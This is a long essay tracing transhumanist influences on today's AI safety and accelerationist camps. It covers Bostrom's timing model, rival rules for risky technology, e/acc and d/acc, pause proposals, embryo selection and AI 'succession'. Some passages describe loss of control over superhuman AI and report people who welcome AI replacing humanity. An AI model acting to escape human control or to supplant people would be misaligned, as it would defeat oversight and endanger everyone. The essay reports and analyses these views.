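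Even a modest concern for future generations lengthens the optimal wait before launch. One commenter rebuilt Bostrom's basic model and assumed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for them. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, the wait grows from eight months to 11 years. The risk at launch drops from about 19% to about 6%, and people now alive could still expect about 1,000 years of life. The same commenter found a mistake in the paper. For an initial risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year, Bostrom's table gives a wait of 14.3 years, but his formula gives 31.4.

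Other replies disputed the assumption that everyone would benefit. If only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires received the 1,400-year treatment, average life expectancy would rise by about four hours, and the highest risk worth taking would fall from 97% to about one in 80,000. The commenter who had rebuilt Bostrom's basic model also noticed that the simplest version doesn't distinguish between a 97% chance of killing everyone and the certain killing of 97% of people so that the rest can live for centuries. Bostrom said he had meant only that life expectancy would rise under his stated assumptions, not that such a risk was acceptable. That describes the model fairly, but he wrote in the abstract that even high probabilities of catastrophe are "often worth accepting".

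### Which camps use which version

The safety camp's use of Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* is well documented. A libertarian investor who blogs as Peter (2007) summarised it, in a post also titled *Astronomical Waste*, as a case for devoting philanthropy primarily to preventing extinction, which suggests that free-market readers did not automatically take it as a call for speed. Bostrom used "astronomical waste" to mean the cost of delay, but effective altruists have cited the article so often to argue for preventing extinction that the phrase has changed meaning. According to their reference entry *Astronomical waste*, writers who cite the idea in support of longtermism typically mean the cost of a failed or flawed expansion into space, and the entry quotes three who use it for extinction. These later writers drew directly on a text by a founder of the World Transhumanist Association, and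 took from it the distinctive premise that it is a loss if people who could exist never do.

However, much of the current case for caution doesn't depend on counting future generations. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, said that without a slowdown there is a one-in-three chance of a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. He wants laboratories to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. If he is right about the danger, a pause could easily pass the 0.76-point test.

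Opponents of a pause have used both versions of the argument. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026), posted on LessWrong on 30 November, argues that a pause would scare off investors and probably bring on a long slump in AI research. It describes never developing superintelligence as worse than a moderate existential risk, and warns that "if no one builds it, everyone dies". Bostrom had used nearly the same words in February, but both lines invert the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, so wolajacy could have thought of the line independently. The worry that humanity might never build superintelligence fits the version in *Astronomical Waste*, while the warning that everyone dies is about people now alive.

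The accelerationist commenter who cited the Schubert study rejected the longtermist version because including 10²³ possible people would make everyone now alive count for almost nothing. The commenter argued instead that a pause would kill billions by delaying medicine, though this depended "in large part" on the risk being low. This is close to de Grey's argument, with AI in place of research on ageing.

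Accelerationists can cite Bostrom's recent paper, and the popular economics blog Marginal Revolution shared its abstract in *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026). But accelerationists were counting the deaths that delay would cause well before the paper appeared. Marc Andreessen did so in his 2023 manifesto, whose long list of "patron saints" includes neither Bostrom nor de Grey. He could have learned the argument outside transhumanism. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that stricter American drug regulation did more harm than good by keeping useful medicines from patients, and free-market writers have complained about slow drug approval ever since.

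## Precaution, renunciation and the sources of accelerationism

People seldom agree on how dangerous a new technology is, which makes it hard to weigh the danger against the downsides of delay. Governments, campaigners and transhumanists were arguing about how to decide without an agreed estimate long before politicians took much interest in AI, and by 2004 they had four rules to choose from. Accelerationists and supporters of a pause now have much the same argument, though they didn't necessarily learn it from the earlier debates.

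### Four rules for dangerous technology

The precautionary principle seems to have begun in German environmental policy, and it has several versions. At the Rio summit of 1992, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of "serious or irreversible damage". The Wingspread statement, which scientists and campaigners issued in the late 1990s, is stronger. It covers any threat of harm to health or the environment, even if nobody has fully established cause and effect, and it doesn't mention cost. It also puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

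In 2004 More, in *The Proactionary Principle*, quoted both versions and offered a replacement. He based it on discussions at an Extropy Institute summit whose speakers included Aubrey de Grey and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Fight Aging!'s *The Proactionary Principle* presents it as an answer to opponents of stem cell therapy and longer lives, so it came directly out of the enhancement debate. More started from the value of people's freedom to innovate and drew several requirements from it:

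- Those who want to restrict a technology must prove their case, using the available science and not popular perception.
- They must count the benefits that a restriction would forgo.
- Known threats take precedence over hypothetical ones, and natural risks count as much as technological ones.
- A restriction is justified only if the possible harm is both severe and significantly probable, and it must be in proportion to that harm.
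- Among the harms to prevent, threats to human life come before threats to other species, immediate threats before distant ones, and irreversible effects before passing ones.

By 2008 he had expanded the rule into ten principles and also shortened it to one sentence, which appears on the blog Strategic Philosophy (2008): "Progress should not bow to fear, but should proceed with eyes wide open."

More was not quite fair to his opponents. He added a third version of the precautionary principle, which would forbid any new technology until someone had proved it harmless, without naming anyone who had proposed it. His complaint that the principle ignores benefits fits that version much better than the Rio version. He was more persuasive when he pointed out that restrictions can also do harm. For example, people in richer countries tend to be healthier, so a rule that holds back economic growth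 may cause deaths.

Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, warned in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species. He dated his unease to the autumn of 1998, when he met Kurzweil in a hotel bar. His main concern, according to The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000), was destructive self-replication. An engineered germ or a microscopic robot might go on copying itself, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Joy proposed "relinquishment", which he defined, as quoted in Danaylov's *Bill Joy At TED* (2010), as limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the search for certain kinds of knowledge. *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000), a reply posted on the Extropy Institute's website in May 2000, called the idea unrealistic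 and accused Joy of ignoring people who had thought about these dangers before him.

Bostrom took the dangers as seriously as Joy did, and thanked him in the acknowledgments of his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. But he doubted that bans would work, because somebody would probably develop any technology that could make a lot of money, and a single breach of a ban on self-replicating machines could be fatal. He thought people had more influence over the order in which technologies arrive. His rule, "differential technological development", is to try to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that "ameliorate the hazards posed by other technologies". For example, vaccines should come before biological weapons.

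The physicist Michael Nielsen thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly. His *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024) compares bans to the locks on his house, which are worth having even though a determined burglar could get in. He adds that opponents of nuclear power seem to have stopped or delayed some kinds of reactor without a ban, by making them expensive to develop.

### A proposal to train a much stronger model

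Suppose a company wants to train a model using ten times the computing power it used for its best one. It expects the model to help discover drugs and find software flaws, and the latter would help both defenders and attackers. Some experts put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at one in ten and others at almost zero, and no test can settle the disagreement before training.

Under the Wingspread version of the precautionary principle, the company would have to wait until it could show that the model was safe, which nobody yet knows how to do. Under the milder Rio version, a regulator could not use the experts' disagreement as an excuse to do nothing, but would have to choose cost-effective measures, such as tight security and outside testing at each stage of training.

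Under More's rule, the company could start unless its opponents showed that a catastrophe was significantly probable. They would also have to count the patients who would miss out on new drugs. If they could support the one-in-ten estimate, they would probably succeed, because nobody can adapt to extinction. But while the experts disagree, the company has the advantage. More's priorities also conflict here, because an AI catastrophe might be both distant, which lowers its priority, and irreversible, which raises it.

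Joy would be less interested in this model. If the research is leading towards machines that can copy and improve themselves, he would want everyone to stop it, even if this model tested well. Good test results might make things worse by encouraging the company to build the next model.

Someone following Bostrom's rule would ask what should come first. A regulator might delay the training run and meanwhile pay for better computer security and ways of monitoring AI. But a model that finds software flaws could itself be a defence if defenders get it first, so two people could apply the rule honestly and give the company opposite instructions. Bostrom's own 2002 paper listed superintelligence among the technologies worth speeding up, because it could reduce other dangers and humanity would have to face its risks at some point anyway. Nielsen calls this passage remarkable and doubts that many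 people would now classify the technology that way. He also gives the example of missile shields, which look defensive but may make a country readier to attack because it feels safe from retaliation.

If everyone accepted the one-in-ten estimate, even More's rule would let a regulator stop the training run. While the estimate is in dispute, the decision depends largely on who has to prove their case. Holbrook and Briggle (2013), in *Knowing and acting*, suggest that how much proof people want before acting depends on what they stand to gain or lose. They had fossil fuel companies in mind, which profit from acting early and don't bear all of the damage. AI companies are in a similar position, but so are patients who need a new drug soon, and the patients' interest isn't commercial.

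### The physics in the first e/acc posts

More's rule resembles what accelerationists now say about AI, so the extropians are an obvious possible source of their ideas. E/acc began on Twitter, where a user called Beff Jezos, later identified as the physicist Guillaume Verdon, introduced it in May 2022, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. Jezos and bayeslord (2022), another anonymous user, published the main early statement, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, on 10 July.

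Their argument starts with the physicist Jeremy England's work on how matter can rearrange itself to absorb energy and give it off as heat. They infer that the universe favours life, intelligence and growing civilisations, because these use ever more energy. They describe capitalism as a form of intelligence that directs resources to whatever helps civilisation grow. They conclude that people should speed the process up and follow the "will of the universe".

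The conclusion doesn't follow, because what tends to happen is not always what ought to happen. A reader made this point in a comment on the post by imagining a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wants her nutrients back in the soil.

Jezos and bayeslord also use a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher to argue against regulation. In a simple version, let pᵢ be the share of the economy held by firms of type i, and fᵢ their growth rate. The average growth rate f̄ is the sum of pᵢ·fᵢ. Types that grow faster than average gain share at the rate pᵢ·(fᵢ − f̄), so the average improves at the rate

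df̄/dt = Σ pᵢ·(fᵢ − f̄)²

which is the variance of the growth rates. If half the economy grows by 2% a year and half by 6%, the variance is 0.0004, and average growth at first rises by 0.04 percentage points a year. If every firm grew at the same rate, the average would not improve at all. Jezos and bayeslord conclude that regulators who make firms more alike slow down progress.

The mathematics is correct, but it assumes that each type's growth rate stays fixed and that one firm's failure doesn't hurt the others. People who fear AI think one firm's failure could kill everyone. The theorem is also about growth, which is not the same as human welfare.

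None of this comes from the extropians. Besides England and Fisher, the post credits the philosopher Nick Land and the investor Balaji Srinivasan. It mentions transhumanism only to criticize it as too attached to the human body. This is an odd complaint, because many transhumanists hoped to run their minds on computers. Jezos and bayeslord therefore either knew little about the older movement or wanted to distance themselves from it.

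Verdon himself gave transhumanism a little more credit. In an early 2023 conversation with Marc Andreessen, transcribed in *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), he said he had a "cosmic posthumanist/transhumanist bent" when he worked in physics. But he and his friends had bonded over mocking effective altruists, and they chose the name e/acc to "troll them a bit". Bayeslord said he had been unsettled by Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which he took to recommend worldwide surveillance, predictive policing and a world government. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* interpreted Bostrom similarly, but a commenter on the essay objected that Bostrom had analysed such measures more than he had recommended them, though he could have been clearer.

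E/acc thus owes its name to effective altruism, and was partly motivated early on by alarm at Nick Bostrom, a co-founder of the World Transhumanist Association. Bostrom influenced e/acc because its founders were reacting against his ideas, not because they adopted them.

Verdon named his company Extropic, and it raised $14.1 million in 2023. The name obviously alludes to the older extropian movement, but "extropy" is also the opposite of entropy, which suits a firm that designs computers around thermodynamics. In Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023), Giulio Prisco, who has called himself an extropian since the 1990s, wrote that e/acc gave him "similar vibes". He thought it was about everything the extropians used to discuss on their mailing lists, from nanotechnology to settling space. Prisco recognised this resemblance after e/acc already existed, so his essay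 isn't evidence of where it came from.

### Whom Andreessen credits

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) ends with a list of 56 "patron saints." By a rough count, 19 are economists, including Adam Smith, Friedrich Hayek and Milton Friedman. The list also includes Land, as well as Verdon and bayeslord under their Twitter names, but it omits More.

The manifesto does contain an argument very like More's. Andreessen calls the precautionary principle an enemy that would have prevented "virtually all progress since man first harnessed fire". In 2004 More had written that the principle would have halted progress, and listed chlorinated water, electricity and X-rays among the things people would have gone without. Andreessen could have got the argument from two of the manifesto's "patron saints". Kurzweil spoke at the summit where More's proactionary principle began, and Kevin Kelly,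 a founding editor of Wired, discussed it on his blog, The Technium.

But More had borrowed too, citing Sam Kazman, a lawyer at a free-market think tank, for his claim that the precautionary principle conflicts with the common law. The economics blog Econlib (2007) praised the proactionary principle for More's use of opportunity cost, a basic economic concept. The extropians also shared the idea of "spontaneous order" with Hayek, whom Andreessen cites directly. Andreessen and More may therefore agree because they drew on the same economists.

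They also differ in a way that is evidence against Andreessen having taken his argument from Max More. In his proactionary principle, More set out conditions under which governments may restrict a technology. Andreessen offers none, and he lists "existential risk" and "risk management" among the names for a campaign to demoralise society. If he did get the argument from More, he left out much of the principle.

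Land's influence is easier to document, because Andreessen credits him with the phrase "techno-capital machine". Breland, in *Merchants of Death*, traces e/acc to Land, whose views are far-right, and reports that its supporters distance themselves from him. That distance is limited, since both the 2022 post and the manifesto name him.

Andreessen nevertheless reverses Land's meaning. In *A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, Land wrote that capital "revolutionizes itself more thoroughly than any extrinsic 'revolution' possibly could", and he did not expect it to serve human purposes. In the Twitter conversation, Andreessen summarised Land as believing that the machine had enslaved mankind, though he admitted he was no expert. In the manifesto he wrote that the machine "works for us". Older accelerationists noticed the change. After the investor Garry Tan defended e/acc by saying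 he was a moderate Democrat who wanted abundance, Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023) mocked it as "a centrist accelerationism".

The simplest explanation is that investors want to make money. Molly White argues in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* that e/acc and effective altruism both put a thin layer of philosophy over the technology industry's usual impulses. Andreessen's firm would benefit from light regulation regardless of his intellectual influences, which helps explain why a joke among a few people on late-night calls soon had rich supporters. The profit motive explains less about Verdon and bayeslord, who were posting anonymously about entropy before any investor took notice.

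### Buterin's debt to Bostrom

*My techno-optimism* (2023), by the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, is the most cautious accelerationist text and the one with the best-documented transhumanist origins. Buterin published it in November 2023 as a reply to Andreessen. He proposed "d/acc", in which the d can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential. He wants people to speed up technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack. His examples include vaccines, cleaner indoor air, more secure software and ways to prove a fact about yourself online without revealing who you are.

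Buterin told effective altruists that d/acc was "a re-branding" of their idea of differential technology development, which goes back to Bostrom's 2002 paper. He thanked Jaan Tallinn and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for their comments, so d/acc has links to the safety camp through both texts and people.

Buterin changed the idea by favouring defences that don't depend on a central authority, because he fears AI would let a handful of people watch and control a whole country. Bostrom had counted surveillance among the technologies that reduce risk, because it would help governments enforce rules. Buterin also rejects the belief that markets will choose the right technologies without help. He points out that the ozone layer is recovering because governments signed a treaty to protect it.

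Nielsen notices that Bostrom's followers and the accelerationists both expect more technology to solve the problems that technology causes, and therefore shift power towards people who understand it.

### Up-wingers

Some accelerationists say they have moved beyond left and right. The transhumanist pioneer FM-2030 made the same claim in the 1970s, when he gave the name "up-wingers" to people who wanted to use technology to escape old human limits. In the Breakthrough Institute's *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part Two*, the sociologist Steve Fuller connects the term to More's work. Fuller expects up-wingers and down-wingers to replace left and right, and wants the proactionary principle to replace the precautionary one in public policy.

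James Pethokoukis, a policy analyst at the conservative American Enterprise Institute, revived the words in his 2023 book *The Conservative Futurist*. He uses "Up Wing" for people who welcome growth and risk, and "Down Wing" for those who put caution and limits first. The terms are unusual enough to be good evidence that his usage descends from FM-2030's, but he leaves out most of FM-2030's politics. Pethokoukis wants faster economic growth, more research and lighter regulation in the United States, whereas FM-2030 wanted a world government.

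Andreessen and the founders of e/acc don't use FM-2030's terms. In their Twitter conversation, the software entrepreneur Amjad Masad contrasted left-right politics, which he thought was about dividing up scarce resources, with an open frontier where everyone can gain. People who dislike both parties often arrive at a similar idea, and Masad could have done so without hearing of FM-2030.

### What the extropians say now

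Max More thinks the debate about AI pays too little attention to the danger of not building it. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* describes an online discussion he had with Anders Sandberg, Natasha Vita-More and Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which he argued that advanced AI might prevent everyone now alive from dying of ageing. The Mindplex writer, a transhumanist, describes a growing split between transhumanists and "doomers".

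The British futurist David Wood, who has long organised transhumanist meetings, objects that More's article on AI risk implies only two choices, to stop AI out of fear or to speed it up for its benefits (Wood, 2023, *The rise of AI beware binary thinking*).

In 2006, well before ChatGPT, More was already warning that global regulation could impose the most restrictive policy on everybody, and suggested industry standards, self-regulation and published report cards instead. AI companies often prefer such measures too, though for their own reasons.

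More can't speak for all the old extropians, though, and Yudkowsky has reached the opposite conclusion. Both men expect superintelligence to matter enormously, and More's principle allows restrictions on a technology that is likely enough to cause a catastrophe. If More came to share Yudkowsky's estimate of the danger, he would have grounds under that principle to support a halt.

### Where calls for a pause come from

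The best-known advocates of a pause in AI research cite precedents other than Joy's relinquishment, though the two ideas sound similar. The open letter that Bengio signed in March 2023 called for a temporary pause, not permanent renunciation. Its examples of technologies that society had already paused were human cloning, changes to the human germline, eugenics and gain-of-function research, which can make germs more dangerous. Its references included Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and a paper that Timnit Gebru co-wrote, but not Joy's essay.

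The choice of examples suggests that the safety camp is not simply transhumanism under another name. In 2004, the World Transhumanist Association opposed any treaty against germline modification. In 2023, people who relied on Bostrom for their fears about AI treated restraint over germline modification as a success to copy.

Other advocates draw on arms control. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in Time magazine for an international limit on computing power, and wrote that governments should be willing to bomb a data centre that exceeded it. Two months later, hundreds of scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

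Bostrom had suggested something similar for nanotechnology in *Existential Risks*. He wanted most countries to agree to regulate and monitor machines that could build dangerous replicators, to put pressure on any country that refused to join, and to use force as a last resort. Yudkowsky's colleague Brian Atkins had commented on the paper, so Yudkowsky may well have known the argument. But the idea was not unique to transhumanists. Israel had bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from getting nuclear weapons.

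Joy also reasoned from arms control, and cited the American decision to give up biological weapons as a model, so he and today's advocates of a pause could have reached similar proposals from the same treaties. His clearest link to the AI safety camp is through Bostrom, who read him and rejected his solution.

People can also want a pause because they distrust whoever would control the technology. Before he wrote *My techno-optimism*, Buterin ran nine small polls on social media, asking people whether they would prefer that one group get advanced AI ten years before everyone else or that it be delayed ten years for all. The group varied between polls and included companies, governments and an international body. A majority chose the delay every time, by at least two to one in seven of the polls. His followers are not a representative sample of the public, but he had also noticed that even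 some libertarians were beginning to worry that new technology would concentrate power.

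## Whether the AI camps still want to change or replace human beings

Transhumanists wanted above all to overcome the limits of human biology. If the AI camps inherited their movement, some of that wish should survive in them. The wish takes several forms. Many people would like medicine to add healthy decades to their lives but have no interest in altering human nature. Some want to make people smarter or alter them genetically, a few of them because they don't want machines to replace us. A smaller group would accept AI as humanity's successor, or even welcome it.

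### Smarter people as an answer to smarter machines

Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay on the Singularity is best known for its predictions about AI, but much of it is about making people smarter. Vinge called this "intelligence amplification" and thought it probably an easier route to superhuman intelligence than AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems. His proposals ranged from letting teams of a person and a computer enter chess tournaments, which now sounds ordinary, to brain implants. He thought an implant carrying only 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients who could otherwise communicate only through menus, and that a connection to the optic nerve might carry a million bits per second.

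Vinge wanted AI research to keep its funding and did not ask for it to be held back while people caught up. He thought a ban would only ensure that somebody else got the technology first. He had hoped amplification would be the safer route, but by the end of the essay he said only that it might give people more options. An early reader warned that amplification could create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that humans had evolved to treat competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might be kinder than an enhanced person. The best outcome he could imagine was "that humans themselves would become their own successors".

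Elon Musk has defended Neuralink, the brain-implant company he co-founded in 2016, in similar terms. He has warned that people could become like house cats to a much smarter AI. He thinks the main obstacle to keeping up is bandwidth, because people take in a great deal through their eyes but can reply only by typing or speaking, which is much slower. A fast enough implant, in his view, would let them merge with AI instead of competing with it. Neuralink's first human trials, which began in 2024, had the more modest aim of letting paralysed people control a computer by thought. That aim resembles Vinge's aid for stroke patients, and achieving it would not show that people can merge with a superintelligence.

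Bostrom was sceptical of the approach. *SRG 4*, a reading group's guide to his book *Superintelligence*, lists his reasons. Implants carry serious health risks, the senses we already have are hard to improve on, and the brain probably has other bottlenecks. A faster connection also wouldn't settle who was in charge. When one member of the group suggested that teams of people and AI could keep AI under control, another replied that most of the team's superintelligence "would come from the AI, not from the people".

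Yudkowsky and Nate Soares would halt AI development and enhance people in the meantime. In the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, their institute said it would seek an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. According to a footnote, both men think humanity should not try to align such systems "at its current level of cognitive ability". They would rather enhance people, for example by uploading (copying a mind onto a computer), and leave alignment to "smarter (trans)humans".

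The proposal to use a halt in AI development to create uploaded minds is the clearest trace of transhumanism in the safety camp's plans. A computer scientist unfamiliar with transhumanism might well call for a halt, but would be unlikely to propose using it that way. The purpose of enhancement has changed since 2003, when Bostrom defended it mainly for its benefits to the people who received it. Yudkowsky and Soares present it as a way to survive AI.

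If the enhancement is genetic, the plan needs a very long halt, because a child conceived today will not be 25 until the early 2050s. One reader of the update preferred to put the effort into stopping AI, because uploading also seemed many decades away and extremely dangerous AI was probably only a few years off. Another worried that even the nicest person, uploaded and left running for millions of subjective years, might destroy everyone else by accident. A third answered that uploaded minds would at least behave more like people than today's AI systems do, and that raising many of them slowly together would limit any one mind's power.

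A person can also share the institute's fear of AI without wanting any of this. One commenter on the effective altruists' own forum thought the best response to the danger was "acceptance" that we are animals and will not live forever, and wanted technology to stagnate while people concentrated on social harmony and the environment. Leon Kass might have agreed with much of that.

### The best of ten embryos

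The same institutes researched embryo selection. Carl Shulman was a research fellow at Yudkowsky's institute when he worked on his 2014 paper with Bostrom about selecting embryos for intelligence, according to MIRI's *New Paper* (2013).

*Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about the paper, explains the method. Shulman and Bostrom simulated ten million couples who each test several embryos and implant the one with the highest predicted IQ. They assumed that predicted IQ varies among a couple's embryos with a standard deviation of 7.5 points, half the figure for the whole population. The average gain over an embryo picked at random is then

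gain = 7.5·e(n)

where e(n) is the expected highest value among *n* draws from a standard normal distribution.

| Embryos tested | e(n) | Average gain in IQ points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 |

The gains shrink quickly. Going from 10 embryos to 100 adds only about seven points, and a clinic usually gets nowhere near 100.

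The assumption of 7.5 points also requires a far better genetic test than anyone had in 2014. Suppose a test explains a share R of the variance in IQ across the population, and the variance in its predictions is half as large among siblings as among strangers. The standard deviation among embryos is then 15·√(R/2), which equals 7.5 only if R is one half.

Published estimates differ mostly because they use different values of R. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, the independent researcher Gwern Branwen took a third as the upper limit of R for tests based on common genetic variants, which put the maximum gain from ten embryos at about nine points. The best test of 2016 would have given about three points, which implies an R of roughly 3%. A sceptical analysis, *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, estimates six points, or an R of about 14%. It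 adds that a person's IQ score typically changes by eight points when they retake the test a month later.

Real patients would gain even less, because the best embryo may not survive freezing or may fail to implant. When Branwen included these losses for two groups of patients, the expected gain from the 2016 test fell to 0.39 points in one group and 0.68 in the other.

Shulman and Bostrom thought iterated embryo selection could achieve much more. A laboratory would pick the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos and repeat the cycle, perhaps every six months. According to the effective altruists' reference entry, *Iterated embryo selection*, this could in theory raise a heritable trait by several standard deviations (for intelligence, one standard deviation is 15 IQ points). The children would be less closely related to the people who raised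 them, and inbreeding would be a danger. Nobody can yet do this with human cells. Commenters on *New article on in vitro iterated embryo selection* pointed out that Yudkowsky's institute had described the idea in some detail before the philosopher Robert Sparrow published on it.

Of these techniques, only repeated selection would clearly take people beyond the normal human range. If average parents picked the best of ten embryos with Shulman and Bostrom's ideal test, their child's expected IQ would be about 111, a score that more than a fifth of people already reach.

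### What parents can buy in 2026

Companies began selling a weaker version of this within a few years. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* (2025), dates the first baby chosen with a polygenic score to 2021. These scores add up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants. The first companies to score embryos predicted only diseases, but by 2025 Nucleus Genomics and Herasight were also predicting IQ.

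NPR's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026) compares the embryo tests that three companies sell. Orchid Health calculates only health risks. Herasight also predicts height, body mass index, longevity and IQ, and Nucleus adds eye colour, baldness, acne and left-handedness. The tests cost up to $50,000, plus thousands more for in vitro fertilisation. The companies say they have scored thousands of embryos for hundreds of prospective parents, and that dozens or perhaps hundreds of children have been born.

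Herasight claims that choosing among five embryos can gain about six IQ points, which would require a test that explains nearly a quarter of the variation in IQ. The company offered three to seven points under its earlier name, Heliospect, according to *How to Make Superbabies*, a LessWrong post that argues for going much further.

Alexander thinks the tests are worth buying for well-off couples who already need fertility treatment and believe the companies' figures. One company charged $3,250 to test five embryos and claimed to lower the risk of type 2 diabetes by 12 percentage points. He considers the resulting price of about $27,000 for each case prevented cheap. He declares a conflict of interest in a footnote about Herasight. He also reports two serious weaknesses. Many scores partly measure family circumstances, so they predict less well when a couple compares embryos that would grow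 up in the same home. The scores also work best for people of European ancestry. By Herasight's figures, choosing among five embryos cuts the risk of diabetes by 47% for a European family and 29% for an African one.

Most professional bodies advise against polygenic embryo screening. Susan Klugman, a former president of the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics, told NPR that current evidence doesn't support the tests' accuracy, safety or clinical value, especially for IQ. *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*, a literature review, cites eight publications in which professional societies warned that the method was not ready for clinics. A study of breast cancer scores, *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing*, found that the differences between embryos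 were usually modest. In Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby*, two bioethicists compared Nucleus to Theranos, the failed blood-testing company, although they saw no sign of deliberate deception. The jobs site Simplify reports that in September 2026 NAD, the American advertising industry's self-regulator, objected to some of Nucleus's claims about IQ and disease, and that an appeal would follow.

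The old worry that parents would treat a designed child as a product has returned too. James Tabery, a bioethicist at the University of Utah, imagines parents telling a child who struggles at school that they had paid for a smart one. The parents NPR interviewed were mainly trying to avoid disease. One father had type 1 diabetes and didn't want to pass it on. Another feared Alzheimer's, though he and his wife also wanted the smartest children possible.

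Some funders of embryo selection are also involved in the argument over AI. According to Sourcery's *Nucleus Launches First Genetically Optimized Embryo*, Nucleus had raised over $32 million from investors that included Founders Fund, the venture firm Thiel co-founded, and Balaji Srinivasan, whom the founders of e/acc credited as an influence. Orchid's founder, Noor Siddiqui, held one of Thiel's fellowships for young entrepreneurs, according to the company profile site YesPress. These links are consistent with the idea that part of the accelerationist camp still wants to improve human biology. But Nucleus's early backers also included the firm of Reddit co-founder Alexis Ohanian, and venture investors fund all sorts of companies that might make a profit.

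Effective altruists seem to have been less interested in cognitive enhancement. A reader of MIRI's 2024 update noted that someone had asked on the forum why the movement had funded no projects on it.

### Machines as heirs

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, predicted that robots would surpass humans. He thought of them as humanity's offspring, who would carry on our culture. He also described how a robot surgeon might transfer a person's mind into a machine piece by piece, which would let people join the robots.

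His view still has defenders. In a 2023 talk called *AI Succession*, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning methods used in much of modern AI, argued that people should prepare for AI to take over from them rather than resist it. The physicist Max Tegmark recalled in *Life 3.0* (2017) that Google co-founder Larry Page defended digital life as the natural next step in cosmic evolution and called Musk a "speciesist" for objecting. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) describes a June 2025 symposium at a San Francisco mansion titled "Worthy Successor: AI and the Future After Humankind". Its host, the market researcher Daniel Faggella, wants to create posthuman intelligence. The condition that a successor be "worthy" matters because anyone who accepts it has a reason to stop an unworthy one.

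Peter Thiel's views became part of this argument in June 2025, when the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat interviewed him. Douthat mentioned people in AI who hope for a "successor species" and asked whether Thiel would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel hesitated long enough for Douthat to remark on it, and said the question implied many others. When Douthat asked directly whether the human race should survive, Thiel answered "Yes", as Complex also reported.

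The hesitation alone is poor evidence that Thiel wants people to die out. He then said he wanted technology to transform people's hearts, minds and bodies, so he may have been wondering whether people changed that much would still count as the human race. He also said he would rather keep his body than become a computer program that simulates him. Torres interprets these remarks as a wish to create a new species that would rule the world, but grants that Thiel does not seem to want separate AIs to replace us.

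### Torres's charge of extinction

Torres uses the term "digital eugenics" for attempts to do away with biology, whether by uploading people or by building AIs to succeed them. Torres thinks either would end humanity, even if its supporters call it progress.

Torres argues that people would not survive uploading, because a copy of your mind would not be you. If it were, then running two copies and deleting one would leave you both alive and dead, which makes no sense. On this view, a world that uploaded everyone and discarded their bodies would have killed everyone. Some philosophers, most famously Derek Parfit, accept that a copy is not strictly the same person but deny that being the same person is what matters in survival. If Torres is right, the objection applies to both the plan in MIRI's footnote and Silicon Valley's hopes of digital immortality.

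Torres also argues from Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which refers to the extinction of "Earth-originating intelligent life" and doesn't mention human beings. If machines replaced us and built a flourishing civilisation, that might not count as an existential catastrophe under this definition, though most people would surely call it one.

The safety camp says it exists to prevent human extinction. MIRI's *The Problem* introduces AI as an extinction threat, and the 2024 update lists "human extinction" and the loss of the future's value as separate outcomes to avoid. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that we would lose control of superhuman AI by default. The camp also asks governments to forbid anyone to build such machines, which it would be unlikely to do if it wanted them to replace humans.

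This is a good answer to the charge that the safety camp wants AI to replace us, but it is less complete about the distant future, because a world run by enhanced or uploaded people might have little room for anyone else. Vinge did consider such people, and in his best case he hoped for "benign treatment" of those who chose to remain unaltered. Whether a plan for enhancement amounts to extinction depends largely on whether people could refuse it and still live well.

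### How common these views are

Torres writes that replacing our species with AI has become "wildly popular within Silicon Valley", and quotes the virtual reality pioneer Jaron Lanier, who says he meets many people in AI who think it would be good to wipe out people. Lanier knows the industry well, and his encounters, like the guest list of a symposium for people interested in succession, show that some people who work on AI hold this view. Neither is a representative sample, so they don't show how common the view is.

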